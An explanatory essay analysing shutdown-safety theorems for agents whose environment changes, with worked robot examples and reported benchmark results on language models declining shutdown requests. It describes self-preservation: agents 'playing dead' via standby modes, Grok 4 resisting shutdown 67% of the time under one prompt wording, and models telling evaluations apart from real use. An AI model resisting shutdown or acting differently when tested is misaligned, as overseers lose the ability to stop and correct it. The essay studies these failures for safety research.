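Its conclusion is also weaker than it may sound because, as Gunter and colleagues point out, anyone can make an environment pass by adding a small chance of shutdown to every action. With a chance of one in a million and one step per second, the robot would run for up to 11.6 days on average, during which it could do a lot of damage or resist its owners.

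### A standby mode that resembles shutdown

Suppose a software update makes the off switch put the robot on standby instead of shutting it down. Standby also gives a reward of 1 per step, but at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the robot wakes up at the workshop entrance.

The entrance is 0.55 from shutdown, so the distance *d* between standby and shutdown satisfies

*d* = 0.9 × (0.999 × *d* + 0.001 × 0.55),

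which gives about 0.005. No other state has a worse match, so this is also the distance between the old environment and the new one. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of waking, it falls to 0.0005. However small the chance is, the robot always wakes up eventually, and it can never shut down. The average time to shutdown from the entrance has gone from one step to infinity.

The counterexample by Gunter and colleagues works the same way. They add a state that is almost identical to shutdown, give it a tiny reward and a small chance of escape, and redirect every route that led to shutdown into this new state. They call this "playing dead", compare it with the behavior of digital organisms in evolution experiments, and describe it as deceptive.

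That description doesn't quite fit their construction. The robot presses the same switch as before, but the switch no longer works, so no policy, however honest, could reach shutdown in the new environment.

A choice between real shutdown and standby comes closer to deception. Suppose the robot always had two off buttons, and the update changes only the second, which now puts the robot in standby. Using that button lowers its total reward of 10 by about 0.009, because the robot occasionally wakes up and has to press it again. A robot that always uses the second button is therefore nearly optimal, but it never really shuts down, even though the first button still works. The guarantee fails because it must hold for every nearly optimal policy, including this one.

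The theorem requires that no other state be within √δ of shutdown, which excludes both cases. The paper's introduction presents this as a condition on the policy, which must not play dead, but the theorem imposes it on the new environment. If a standby mode exists, the theorem does not cover even a robot that would never choose it.

The theorem also needs every old shutdown state to correspond to a real shutdown state after the update. Otherwise, an update that deleted shutdown and left only standby would meet the stated condition, because there would be no shutdown state for standby to be close to.

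### New jobs and new actions

Whether a new job counts as a small change depends on its reward and where its actions lead. Suppose a robot that enters the original workshop now gets job D one time in fifty and job A otherwise, and it can switch itself off in either job.

| Job D pays per step | Closest old state | Distance | What a robot in job D does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | Job A | 0.01 | Soon shuts down |
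| 0.75 | Job A and shutdown, equally | 0.25 | Soon shuts down |
| 0.99 | Shutdown | 0.01 | Loses only 0.09 if it works forever |
| 1.5 | Shutdown | 0.5 | Does best to work forever |

In the first row, job D is another bench, and the theorem can cover it. In the second and fourth rows, job D is too far from everything in the old environment for the theorem to give any guarantee, although the robot in the second row would still shut down.

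The third row shows a more ordinary version of playing dead. The metric compares only rewards and the states that actions lead to, so it treats a working robot and one that is off as similar if both states give almost the same reward. Job D is within √δ of shutdown, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A new job that could lead the robot to stay on is therefore either a large change or too similar to shutdown for the guarantee to cover.

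Using the worst-matched state is a cautious choice. Song and colleagues compare a maze of four squares with the same maze after an obstacle has blocked one of them. The blocked square has no good match, so the distance between the mazes is 20, although the other squares have matches at distances of 0, 5 and 10. They also propose averaging over all states, which gives 8.75. An average suits their purpose of choosing an earlier task that could help an agent learn a new one. It is less suitable for shutdown, because one poorly matched standby mode among a thousand ordinary states would barely change it.

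*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) instead defines the distance between two environments as the distance between their starting states. By that measure, a job D that pays 1.5 changes the robot's environment by only 0.018 because the robot rarely gets the job, but a robot that gets it has no reason to shut down.

The distance that Gunter and colleagues use is defined only when both environments have the same actions, so it does not cover a robot that gains a new one, such as turning a door handle. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) removes this restriction by matching each action with its closest counterpart, as Song and colleagues do with states. A third off button would then add no distance, while a handle that opens the door to a very different job could add a lot. Tao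 and colleagues prove that the best achievable rewards in two states differ by at most the distance between them, but they do not extend the shutdown theorem, so its guarantee still does not cover new actions.

### Language models as policies on embeddings

The second theorem by Gunter and colleagues applies to one fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and doesn't require a reward function or a nearly optimal agent. The model turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. Gunter and colleagues treat the state as this embedding plus any facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can produce, and the policy is the model itself.

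Safety here means the probability that the model eventually reaches shutdown from a given set of starting points. Developers can estimate it by running the model many times in a sandbox. The environment may then change in two ways: the embeddings move, for example because users phrase their requests differently, and the probabilities of what happens after each action shift. Gunter and colleagues measure the total change as

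½ × (number of states) × *b* × (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in probabilities),

where *b* is a limit on how fast the model's output probabilities change as an embedding moves. They prove that for small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than the size of the change times

*K* × (1 + *K*) × (number of shutdown states), with *K* = 1/(1 − λ).

The number λ (the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for states from which shutdown is still possible) describes how slowly the outcome is settled. If a robot has a 10% chance at each step of leaving those states for good, λ is 0.9, *K* is 10, and the multiplier with one shutdown state is 110. If the chance is 1%, the multiplier is 10,100. Slow processes have weaker guarantees because a small change has more steps in which to take effect.

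Suppose a robot controlled by a language model shuts down in 98% of test runs, and the multiplier is 110. A change of 0.0001 could lower that figure to 96.9% at worst. But in an environment with 1,000 states and *b* equal to 1, moving a single embedding by 0.0000002 uses up the whole 0.0001. Real language models have vastly more possible inputs, and Gunter and colleagues warn that *b* may be very large. The theorem shows that the probability of shutdown can't drop suddenly, but it is unlikely to give developers a usable number.

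But the probability of eventually shutting down can jump upward. If a robot is stuck in a job forever and an update adds a tiny chance of shutdown at every step, this probability goes from 0 to 1.

The two theorems also treat standby differently. Under the first, sending the robot to standby instead of shutdown is a small change because the two states are close. Under the second, it is a large change if standby was already on the list of states, because redirecting the off switch moves the entire probability of that transition. If standby was not on the list, the second theorem doesn't apply, since it covers states moving but not appearing or splitting.

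### Measuring the distance to an unseen environment

Using the first theorem requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities of both environments. Even then, the calculation takes a lot of computing time. Doubling the number of states in both environments increases the worst-case time more than 32-fold.

Tao and colleagues give a formula for how much data is enough when the probabilities are unknown. For two environments of four states each, with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, estimating distances to within 0.01 on the scale of the bench example with 95% confidence takes about 24 million samples of each action in each state. Their practical procedure therefore keeps only the states of the new environment that have enough samples. They apply it to a wireless network, using data from the real network to select the simulations that resemble it most.

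This works for an existing environment with a long record of observations. It is much less useful for finding a standby mode. If a robot on standby has a 1 in 1,000 chance of waking at each step, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 observations include no awakening, and standby then looks exactly like shutdown. The comparison also leaves out any state that never appears in the data.

Owners could also use the theorem in reverse, working out δ first and permitting only changes whose distance stays below it. They can do this for planned changes, such as a renovation or a software update. They couldn't do it for surprises like those SAIL-ON's evaluators introduced, because they would have no distance to compare with δ.

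### Shutdown requests in three settings

No published work appears to have applied either theorem to a trained agent. The closest evidence comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and tested seven language models on them. It used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions of real developers from the SWE-chat dataset. The models could check a signature to see whether a request was genuine.

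| Share of requests not followed | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. Qwen's results show that good behavior in one programming environment doesn't guarantee it in another. They don't contradict either theorem, because nobody measured how far apart the settings are. The settings also differ in their interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap.

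Comparisons within one setting are more informative. Two of the requests ended with the same order to cease all task activity and terminate immediately, but one attributed the order to a human overseer and the other to a production incident. On SWE-chat, the models failed to follow the overseer request in 0.4% of cases and the incident request in 2.4%. Kimi K3 failed to follow the incident request in 7.4% of cases.

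A change in wording can also greatly reduce resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reports that in the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 resisted shutdown 67% of the time when the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority over the current task. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%. Either such a change in wording moves the embeddings a long way, or the model's output changes quickly as they move. In both cases, the second theorem's bound would be weak.

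Biyani and colleagues recorded the response to a single request, whereas both theorems concern whether the agent ever shuts down. An agent that refuses ten requests and accepts the eleventh would do badly in their test but could still satisfy the first theorem.

Agents may also be able to tell a test from real use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat. Gunter and colleagues expect the embeddings of tests and real use to be further apart in more capable models, which would weaken their bound. Developers with access to a model's internals could check this by comparing its embeddings of the test transcripts with those of ordinary sessions.
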